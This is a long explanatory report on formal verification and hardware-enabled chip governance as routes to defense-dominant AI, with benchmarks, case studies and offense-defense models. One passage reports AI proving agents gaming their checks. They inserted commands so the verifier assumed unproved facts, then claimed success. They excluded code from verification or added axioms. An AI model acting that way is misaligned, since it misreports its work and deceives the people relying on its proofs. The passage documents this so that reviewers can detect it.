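# Formal verification and hardware-enabled governance as a route to defense-dominant AI: feasibility and open problems

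## What defense dominance means, and how proofs and chips might bring it about

Defense-dominant AI is a hypothetical situation in which advanced AI makes protecting oneself cheaper or more reliable than attacking, so that neither attacks nor preemptive strikes are worthwhile. Some researchers believe two technologies could help bring it about. The first, formal verification, uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program, a circuit or an AI model satisfies a specification, which is an exact statement of what it must or must not do. The second, hardware-enabled governance, uses features in AI chips or servers to verify or restrict how people use the hardware. Formal verification has been a field of computer science since the 1980s, while the most ambitious chip designs date only from the mid-2020s.

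Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the broader idea a popular name, d/acc. He set out the idea in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin's (2025) follow-up, *d/acc*, explains that the name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that favor defense without giving central authorities more power. He argues that where offense has the advantage, either catastrophe remains a constant risk or somebody poses as the protector and rules permanently. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, when many people were concluding in May 2026 that AI bug-finding had made secure code impossible, Buterin disagreed, citing AI-assisted formal verification as a major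 reason.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much bolder claim that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They reason that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. In the world they describe, data-center chips run only programs certified as safe, and DNA synthesis machines operate only when given a safety proof.

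David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, works on both technologies. He directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he is now a technical advisor. In his talk *flexHEG*, he said that if attackers and defenders of software both reach the limit of their abilities, "the defender just wins". He was less sure about physical attacks on hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, makes the claim only for "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires.

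On the hardware side, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes security systems for AI chips that would let states make commitments their rivals can check. Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, were among the co-authors. The paper is about restraint between governments, which is very different from bug-free code, and treating the two as one claim causes much confusion.

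### The offense-defense balance

The vocabulary of defense dominance comes from the study of war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened every country with a coast or overseas trade. Jervis found that the severity of this dilemma depends mostly on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

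He split the advantage into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

Whether an arms race ends depends on how much it costs to offset a rival's buildup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs half as much as the buildup itself. An increase of 100 then provokes a response of 50, which provokes at most 25, and the total never exceeds 200. If offsetting 100 costs 120, each response is larger than the last and the total has no limit. In a crisis, the danger depends on timing, because a state that expects to lose by waiting has a reason to attack even if it only wants to be left alone.

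Applied to AI, the offense-defense balance is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with the resources needed to prevent the attack. The attack might be a break-in at a power company or the theft of a trained model. Defense dominance means the balance favors the defender enough that attacks and preemptive strikes are not worthwhile.

Jervis combined his two variables into four situations, and attached a historical or imagined case to each.

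| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and peaceful states can often all be secure. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible. Peaceful states get warning. Jervis's imagined case is a world of missile submarines that navies can hunt down. | Doubly stable. Jervis's nuclear case is a world of missile submarines that nobody can find. |

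Jervis thought that European statesmen before the First World War behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world, although the technology of the day, including trenches and machine guns, would have supported the doubly stable one if anyone had understood it. A defensive advantage does little to calm rivals who do not believe in it. Machine-checkable proofs are attractive partly because outsiders can rerun the check, whereas they must judge most defenses by reputation until someone attacks.

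### Why verification matters even where attack stays cheap

Jervis wrote that an advantage for defense can only soften the security dilemma, while a clear distinction between offensive and defensive postures "comes close to abolishing it". With that distinction, peaceful states can recognize one another, they get warning because an aggressor has to build attacking weapons before using them, and they can agree to ban those weapons.

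By default, AI development offers no such distinction. A data center full of accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, looks the same from outside whether it is training a medical model or a system for breaking into foreign networks. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers patch them or intruders exploit them. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspection. Weapons require far more highly enriched uranium than power stations do, and inspectors can measure the enrichment level, but computations leave no physical trace for inspectors to find.

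Tools that let outsiders check what chips have computed would supply the otherwise missing distinction between offensive and defensive uses of AI. They would move the world down a row in Jervis's table, to where the two can be told apart, even if attacking remained as easy as before.

According to Jervis, warning helps only if the forbidden preparation is hard to disguise and takes a fair amount of time. Nuclear inspectors can schedule their visits by estimating how long a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that AI has no mature science for a similar estimate, and that new capabilities can arrive relatively unexpectedly. Warning is therefore the benefit that carries over least well to AI. Jervis also expected that where offense has a very large advantage, even a peaceful state would consider striking first, whatever it could observe.

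Purely defensive equipment does not always reassure a country's neighbors either. Germany's western fortifications in the 1930s worried Central Europe because they would keep France out while Germany turned east. Similarly, a government with provably secure networks could attack others with less fear of retaliation in kind. Distributing the verification tools widely reduces this problem. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said his programme would release its toolkit as open source.

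### Two causal routes

Proofs can make the targeted software harder to attack. An intruder succeeds by finding an input that drives a program into a state its designers never intended. ARIA argues that if engineers specify every permitted behavior and prove that the code stays within it, no such input exists, so searching harder or with more computing power does not help with that class of attack. On this view, attackers' current advantage, that they need only one way in while defenders must guard them all, would be a by-product of how people write software today.

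ARIA limits the claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which exclude those that rely on tricking employees, misconfigured systems, supply-chain tampering or physical side channels (information leaked through, for example, electromagnetic emissions). It estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. On that estimate, even flawless proofs everywhere would not prevent the other 60 to 70 percent of today's losses, and some attackers would switch to methods that the proofs don't cover.

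Chip controls act on the attacker, or on the relationship between rivals. The case for them rests partly on the concern that defensive technology might not mature in time. AI safety researchers raised this concern in response to Buterin's 2023 essay, and he found it the most compelling objection. They told him that strong AI might be only a few years away, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work.

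Hardware could favor defense by limiting the computing power available for attacks. Buterin says that if he came to think liability law was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In one version, industrial AI hardware would stop running unless it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. The signatures would authorize either all devices or none, so nobody could use them to shut down a single country or company.

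Hardware could also make it possible to verify promises of restraint. When asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse treat this as a case of the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both prefer a deal but still refuse it because neither can tell whether the other is keeping it.

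Jervis's models show when verification is enough to sustain cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, a group of hunters eats best if all of them stay at their posts, and a hunter deserts to chase a rabbit only out of fear that someone else will. Evidence that the others are staying is therefore enough to keep each hunter in place. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, evidence alone is not enough, because desertion pays even when the others stay. Yet each player would give up the ability to cheat if the rest had to give it up too. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the flexible chip design, addresses this harder case. It aims for hardware that makes it technically impossible for any party to break the rules alone, because punishment after an AI catastrophe might come too late to matter. Whether chips would have to block prohibited uses or only report them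 depends on which game the United States and China are playing, which is an open question.

Successful hardware-enabled governance would produce a stable agreement rather than a technical advantage for defenders. If two states verifiably limited the size of the models they train and one later withdrew, hospitals and power grids would be as easy to attack as they would have been without the agreement, except for any repairs made while it held. A proof about a program would remain valid even if a state left the treaty. Nuclear weapons also produced stability without a way to block an attack. Jervis judged the result equivalent to a dominant defense because security was fairly cheap and neither side gained by striking first. That stability depended on the threat of retaliation, whereas a verified AI agreement would depend on detection and on chips that block prohibited computations.

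Withholding chips shifts the balance somewhat by making attacks harder for anyone outside the agreement, but only attacks that need large amounts of governed hardware. Buterin himself noted that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 reached the top quality of its day at a training cost of about $6 million, and he took this as a sign that rules tied to training cost become outdated. Withholding chips is also in tension with his support for decentralization, because a mechanism that can stop the world's AI chips centralizes a great deal of power, no matter how many signatures are needed to use it.

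### Proofs, signing keys and attestation

A proof can show that a program meets its specification on every possible input, while testing checks only the inputs tried. Suppose a program copies each message it receives into a 256-byte space. A longer message can overwrite neighboring memory, and attackers have long used such overflows to seize control of machines. The specification might therefore say that the program writes at most 256 bytes for any message. The proof considers two cases. If the message has 256 bytes or fewer, the program copies exactly that many. If it has more, the program rejects it and writes nothing. Every message falls into one of these cases, so the limit always holds.

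Proofs about real systems run to many thousands of steps and are hard to find, but checking them is mechanical. A small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof, so an untrusted AI system can do the searching while people trust only the checker. Most of the current optimism about cost depends on proofs being easier to check than to find.

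The example also shows how a correct proof can mislead. The specification limits what the program writes but not what it reads, so a program that satisfied it might still leak the contents of nearby memory. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password could get in without violating that specification. Every proof also rests on a trusted computing base, which is everything the guarantee depends on and the proof assumes works correctly. For the copying program, this includes the processor and the compiler that turned the source text into machine instructions, unless somebody has verified those too.

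Signing keys let a distant party check who made a statement. Each key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that message and was made with the matching private key. In practice, nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

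Attestation is a statement, signed with a key held in the hardware, about which device a machine is and what software it runs. Typically the manufacturer places a private key inside the chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The verifier then checks the signature and looks up the fingerprint in a list of approved programs. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

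A proof establishes properties of a program, and attestation lets someone far away check that a chip is running that program. A rival government needs both, because a proof that software is safe doesn't help if the data center is running something else. But an attestation covers only the chip that signs it. It provides no evidence about other chips in an undeclared building, and an owner who extracts the chip's private key can use any computer to forge valid attestations while the chip runs a different program.

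### The conditions that must hold

The full claim is that proofs and chips together can make advanced AI favor the defender and keep rivals at peace. It depends on all of the following.

1. Engineers can prove that security-critical software has no exploitable bugs, at a price its users will pay and against specifications that cover real attacks.
2. Proven software raises the attackers' costs by more than the defenders', even after attackers switch methods, and goes on doing so as both sides invest more, a scaling problem that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have analyzed in general terms.
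3. Guarantees extend to AI systems themselves, or at least to the actions they can take. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems carrying proofs will mostly not be neural networks, which is what today's leading models are.
4. Authorities can establish where accelerators are and make their operation depend on a license.
5. Chips can enforce rules that the parties are able to update, as in the flexHEG design, which puts a small rule-checking processor and the AI chip inside one protective casing.
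6. Inspectors can learn what a data center has computed without seeing the model or the data.
7. The hardware withstands an owner who has physical possession of it and the resources of a state.
8. Legislators, chipmakers and data-center operators adopt the mechanisms in time, and find some answer for the installed base, the chips already in use that new requirements do not reach.
9. Rival governments keep to the agreement, which requires at a minimum that they detect violations early enough to respond.

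Failing some conditions on this list would do more damage than failing others. Verified software would protect its users even if every chip mechanism failed. The chip mechanisms, however, depend on verified software, because attackers can target the code that checks the rules inside each device, so that code needs the kind of proof the first condition describes. They depend just as heavily on the seventh condition, because an owner who can open the casing and copy the key can forge the evidence the agreement relies on.

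## Proving that software has no exploitable bugs

In 2009, researchers finished proving that an operating-system kernel of nearly 10,000 lines does what its designers specified, a project that took about 25 person-years. By 2026, AI systems had made such proofs so much easier to write that, for small programs, writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle. The harder problems are stating the right property to prove and knowing what the proof leaves out.

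### From a component to a checked proof

The first step is to choose which component to verify, because most software isn't worth the effort. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) recommends the parts that protect everything else, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code.

One line of a search program illustrates the remaining steps. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. If lo and hi are the first and last positions still being searched, the obvious code for the middle is (lo + hi)/2.

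The next step is to write the specification, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what must be true before the code runs, here that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ 2,147,483,647, the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The postcondition is what must be true of the result, here that it equals (lo + hi)/2 rounded down, calculated in ordinary arithmetic, where numbers have no maximum size.

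Engineers then need a mathematical model that behaves as the code would on a real machine. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the company Asymptotic that translates Rust programs into Lean, a language for writing proofs. In the translation, every arithmetic operation returns either a value or a failure, and an addition that overflows returns a failure.

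Proving the obvious code correct would require showing that lo + hi never exceeds 2,147,483,647, but it can. If lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 1,600,000,000, the sum is 3,100,000,000. On a typical processor the sum wraps around to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program tries to read memory far before the start of the list. Ordinary testing would probably miss the bug, since only a list with more than a billion entries triggers it.

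Changing the code to lo + (hi − lo)/2 fixes the problem, and the proof then goes through.

1. Since 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the difference hi − lo lies between 0 and hi, so the subtraction cannot overflow.
2. Half the difference, rounded down, is no more than hi − lo. Adding lo therefore gives at most hi, and the addition cannot overflow either.
3. Because lo is a whole number, it makes no difference whether the code adds it before or after rounding. The result equals (2·lo + hi − lo)/2 rounded down, which is (lo + hi)/2 rounded down, as the postcondition requires.

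With the numbers above, the new code returns 1,550,000,000. But the proof relies on the precondition. If lo could be −2 billion while hi was 2 billion, the subtraction would overflow, so the engineers must also prove that all code that calls this line satisfies the precondition.

A machine then checks the proof. In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes out the full proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. In Dafny and Verus, programmers add hints to the code and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. This is often quicker, but users generally have to trust the solver, which is itself a large program.

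The last step is to list the trusted computing base, which for the midpoint line contains the translation from Rust into Lean, Lean's kernel, the Rust compiler and the processor. Some of these can at least be tested. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 19,555 test cases through both the Rust programs and their Lean translations and found no disagreement.

### seL4 and the HACMS trials

The kernel from 2009, seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 of the C lines, but not the assembly or startup code. The 25 person-years include new research and tools. Fisher and colleagues give later figures of about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. They count two person-years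 for building the kernel, 11 for proving it correct and nine for improving the tools.

The original theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves only as the kernel's abstract specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows and many other classic bugs. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that the kernel enforces access rights and that its compiled machine code matches the C, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) point out in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that the verified kernel runs on one processor core and that its proofs do not cover devices that write directly to memory.

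The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested seL4 against attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. The red team of professional penetration testers had all the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each attempt. The team was not allowed physical access to the vehicles, and the program assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

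At the start, Fisher and colleagues report, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines, by the count of DARPA (2025), and proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory-safe, so attacks that corrupt memory do not work.
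- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or unauthenticated.
- Every well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller. (Jamming can still stop messages from arriving.)

In its next six weeks the red team failed to break in.

In the second, harder round, engineers split the communications computer into two partitions under seL4, one running the security-critical code and the other running ordinary Linux with a camera application. They gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition to simulate a successful break-in. The attackers destroyed the camera application but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. The same defenses held on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. At the end of the program, DARPA repeated the attack with two test pilots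 on board, and it failed again.

In the trials, skilled attackers with complete knowledge of the system and a foothold inside the machine could not cross a boundary that seL4 enforced, which is convincing evidence of isolation. Darren Cofer, an engineer on the project, made a much broader claim in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). He said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The three properties above are narrower than that, and they don't establish that all 80,000 lines are functionally correct. The red team also reported flaws during development so that engineers could fix them in the next version.

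### What AI provers have changed

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, describes verified code generation as producing a program, its specification and the proof. Benchmarks differ in which of these they supply and which the model must produce, and scores depend heavily on this split.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models had success rates of 82.2 percent in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. *VeriContest* (2026) tested coding, specification and proof separately, using about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. The best model scored 97.51 percent at writing code from a description and 57.16 percent at writing the specification, but only 13.82 percent at proving given code against a given specification. It completed all three tasks together on 6.76 percent of the problems.

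Proof scores rose quickly after VeriContest appeared in May 2026. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems that their tool derived from the problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Part of the improvement comes from easier conditions, since the May figures were for first attempts in Verus, whereas these agents worked in Lean and could submit each proof up to 40 times. But better models seem to matter more. When the company reran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

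This is a company's report on its own product, and it covers short programs that came with specifications already written. Larger software is still harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built 43 multi-module projects from real code repositories and asked agents to write both the code and the proofs. The strongest agent completed 27, and ten were not completed by any agent tested. Agents tended to work on each specification separately, but the hard ones needed a shared library of intermediate results about how the modules fit together.

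Models' success in mathematics is limited evidence that they can verify software. The security company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that because models can now help to settle open problems in mathematics, they can make software verification practical. Ye and colleagues caution that a proof about a program is structured differently from a mathematical proof, because it must track data structures and side effects as the program runs. *A benchmark for vericoding* suggests that models did worst in Lean because their training in that language was mostly on mathematics. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks in Coq (the former name of Rocq) almost entirely omit concurrency and shared memory, two of the main reasons real software is hard to verify.

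Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code that runs on several cores at once. Their main theorem is that if a user types "echo hello world", the console can display only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors, whatever order the cores run in and even after power failures. The theorem applies to the compiled machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It does not guarantee that the system will print anything, and the proofs do not rule out data leaks between processes.

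The work took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, or about $0.45 per line of code. The cost excludes rented computers and the time of the two authors, who designed the overall plan and typed 6,058 prompts. Several times, an agent spent days producing lemmas without making progress, until the authors stopped it and restated the goal. The verification found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel.

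Two older objections to verification look weaker after this project. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code because it is much easier to develop a program and its proof together, but xv6 already existed and its developers had not designed it for verification. The second objection is that every change to a program breaks its proof. The xv6 proofs needed updating 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time.

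It is unclear whether the savings extend to large programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that proof effort grows with the square of code size, using seL4 alone as the baseline, at 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. By that rule, xv6 should have taken about 8.9 person-years. It took two people 102 days, or about 0.56 person-years, which is roughly 16 times faster. The essay expected a speedup of three to ten times over the next few years. But if effort grows with the square of code size, a 16-fold speedup lets the same team handle a program only four times as large. For systems the size of Linux, which has about 40 million lines, the essay suggests proving only critical portions, or proving the design instead of the code, as engineers at Amazon Web Services have done.

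The human time needed to verify commercial security software is also falling. Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet had AI agents write and verify cryptography and network protocols in SPARK, a version of the Ada language built for proof. He estimates in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) that this took 20 to 40 times less human time than doing it by hand, although he bases the figure on a single comparison. Most of his proofs show that the code cannot fail while running, for example by overflowing, but not that it computes the right answer.

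| System | Code | Proof | Reported effort | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (Fisher and colleagues) | About 10,000 lines | About 480,000 lines | 13 person-years, excluding tools | C code follows its abstract specification |
| xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by tools | 102 days, two authors, under $3,000 in AI subscriptions | Kernel invariants hold and console output follows a stated model |
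| SPARK collection (Philipp) | 77,700 lines | 49,280 proof obligations | 16 hours of supervision and €150 for three of the modules | Mostly the absence of run-time errors |
| VeriContest programs (Serbanuta and colleagues) | 1,007 short programs | 1,325 theorems | 35 hours of running time and $1,792 | Each program meets a supplied specification |

Some verified code is already in everyday use. The messaging app Signal has a protocol called SPQR to protect conversations against future quantum computers. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the company helped Signal's engineers write mathematical models of the protocol, which an automatic tool rechecks as part of Signal's routine software tests. Cryspen also supplied a verified implementation of one of its cryptographic algorithms. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that a much larger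 effort, Signal Shot, began in April 2026, when two nonprofits, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, challenged the community to verify Signal's software. Slides by Tegmark (2026) show specifications and proofs under way for parts of SPQR and for a cryptographic library Signal depends on.

### How proofs fail in use

The simplest failure is an empty specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the system's answers to a standard set of coding problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but not whether the answer was right. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. The 1.9 percent figure probably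 overstates the problem slightly, because it excludes programs with meaningful postconditions written directly into them. A reviewer can catch missing postconditions with an automated search that takes a few milliseconds per program.

Weak specifications are harder to spot. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list but whose specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a program that always returns 0 passes. Similarly, if the postcondition in the midpoint example required only that the result lie between lo and hi, code that always returned lo would satisfy it, and the search would go through the list one entry at a time. A reviewer can look for such gaps by turning the specification into a program and checking whether it rejects answers known to be wrong. VeriContest supplies deliberately corrupted answers for this purpose.

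A specification can also be precise and wrong. Philipp's agents wrote an implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, and put two fields in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The error appeared when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. In another module, the code was right for the smallest version of an algorithm, but published test values for the larger versions showed that it was wrong for those. Tests against independent software are valuable because an agent that misreads a standard can repeat the mistake in the code, the specification and its own tests.

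Sometimes a theorem's assumptions exclude the very problem it is meant to address. Late in the xv6 project, the authors learned that their theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither author had read in full. Reviewers can guard against such mistakes by reading the theorem's statement and every definition it relies on. For the xv6 console theorem, that means reading 4,627 lines plus the hardware model, instead of 1.6 million lines. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

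AI agents may also cheat. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete some proofs, it inserted commands that made the verifier assume the missing facts, then reported success. After he banned this, agents began excluding code from verification. An agent on the xv6 project altered the kernel and added an axiom to get around a bug it had not noticed. Proof assistants can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Serbanuta and colleagues reject any proof that uses an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones or changes a single byte of the theorem's statement.

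Bugs also remain in the unproved code around a proof. The best-studied case is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues describe how the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part its proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, he had found none in the proved core, although every other compiler he tested had bugs in the corresponding part. This is some of the best evidence that proofs work, and it is also a reason for reviewers to concentrate their testing on the trusted computing base.

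Proofs of functional correctness do not cover side channels. A program can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes. Philipp used two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to check whether his code's timing depended on secret data, and required every new version to pass. Such tests can detect leaks but cannot prove that there are none.

Finally, the hardware may not match the model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor design. They also compared their own model of the whole machine with two hardware designs and an emulator, and found 35 discrepancies using 77 tests. These comparisons can catch a wrong model, but not a malfunction in a correctly designed chip. If heat or a deliberate voltage spike makes a processor add two numbers incorrectly, the program reads the wrong memory even though the midpoint proof remains valid.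 To test for such faults, a reviewer would have to disturb real chips and observe how they behave.

### Elimination or one layer among several

Some advocates expect proofs to eliminate nearly all vulnerabilities. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, said that formal methods could eliminate most of the military's software vulnerabilities, Aviation Week reported. Galois calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need" but offers no measurements. DARPA also expects savings, arguing that a slightly larger investment at the start practically eliminates debugging (*US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

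Philipp drew a more modest conclusion from the defects in his own work. He regards proof as the strongest of several checks, alongside published test values, trials against independent software and human review, because each caught faults the others missed. Fisher and colleagues, who ran the most successful demonstration of the technology, also treat implementation errors as only one part of the security problem.

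Much of the disagreement is about how many bugs violate rules that are easy to state. Memory safety is the optimists' strongest example. It means the same thing in every program, so engineers can specify it once, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 percent of all security vulnerabilities to violations of it. Nearly eliminating these vulnerabilities is a realistic goal in code that is covered by proofs or written in memory-safe languages. For login rules or key derivation, somebody has to write the correct rule for each system, and making proofs easier to produce does not show that the rule is right.

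Even with proofs that take less work, most existing software will remain unproved for now, including the largest operating systems and web browsers. The practical approach, which HACMS tested, is to prove the small component that separates programs from one another and assume that attackers will take over some of the rest. In the HACMS test, the quadcopter kept flying after the red team disabled its camera application.

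## Testing whether proven software shifts the advantage to defenders

A proven component protects the people who run it, but attackers who cannot get through it will look for flaws in the surrounding code or steal a password instead. Whether proofs shift the overall balance depends on how many attacks need a software flaw, and on which side gains more as AI makes both better at finding flaws.

### When both sides search harder

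In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that doubling the budgets for both attacking and defending a piece of software helps attackers if the budgets were small and defenders if they were already large.

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the offense-defense balance with a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Some earlier definitions used a fixed ratio instead, so if it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, it should take $6 million to overcome $2 million. But the ratio can change with the level of investment. For example, an attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value.

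Their software model counts zero days, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. A system has N flaws, and each unit of effort uncovers one of them on average, at random, until none are left. The attacker's expected stock of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender missed. If there are ten flaws and both sides spend equal effort, the attacker gets 0.9 zero days at one unit of effort each, 2.5 at five, 0.9 at nine, and none at ten. The attacker gains at first because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later the defender has found nearly all of them, leaving little to exploit.

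Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. They expect it wherever a defender can hold any point it fully covers, and leaves gaps at first but eventually has the resources to cover every point.

### A system with 100 flaws

A small model with invented numbers shows how good defenders would have to be at finding flaws. A system has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability s, and the defender immediately patches whatever it finds. The probability that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is s(1 − s), so the probability that the attacker holds at least one unpatched flaw is 1 − (1 − s(1 − s))^100.

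| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Unpatched flaws the attacker holds, on average | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

In a system with 100 flaws, defenders are no safer when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws than when both find 1 percent. In either case, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of finding a flaw the defenders missed. Larger systems are harder to protect. With 1,000 flaws, the attacker's chance is still 63 percent even if both sides find 99.9 percent. A head start helps defenders only if it is very large. If they find 90 percent of 100 flaws and attackers find only 10 percent, the attacker's chance is again 63 percent. Defenders must find 99 percent to lower it to about 10 percent.

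Proof reduces the number of flaws instead of improving the search for them. If proofs eliminate a class that accounts for 70 of the 100 flaws, the attacker's chance at s = 0.99 falls from 63 to 26 percent. At s = 0.5 it stays above 99.9 percent, because 30 flaws still give the attacker many opportunities. Within the proven class, the attacker's skill no longer matters because there are no flaws to find. Bug-hunting never gives that assurance, because a defender who has fixed 99 flaws cannot tell how many remain. The flaws that proof leaves include mistakes in the specification and faults in the trusted computing base.

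The independence assumption leaves out a possible advantage for defenders. If both sides run the same AI model on the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender will patch them. In the extreme case, where the attacker finds only flaws the defender also finds, the attacker's chance is zero at every value of s. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may overlap more than human experts do. The overlap would shrink if an attacker had a newer model, or used far more computing power on one target than its owner could.

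The assumption of immediate patching matters even more. If defenders patch only a share p of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them, the attacker's chance of being able to use any given flaw becomes s(1 − ps), which rises with s as long as ps is below one half. So if defenders patch less than half of what they find in time, every improvement in discovery that both sides share helps the attacker. And if both sides find everything but defenders patch only 90 percent in time, the attacker can still use ten flaws.

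### AI attackers in 2026

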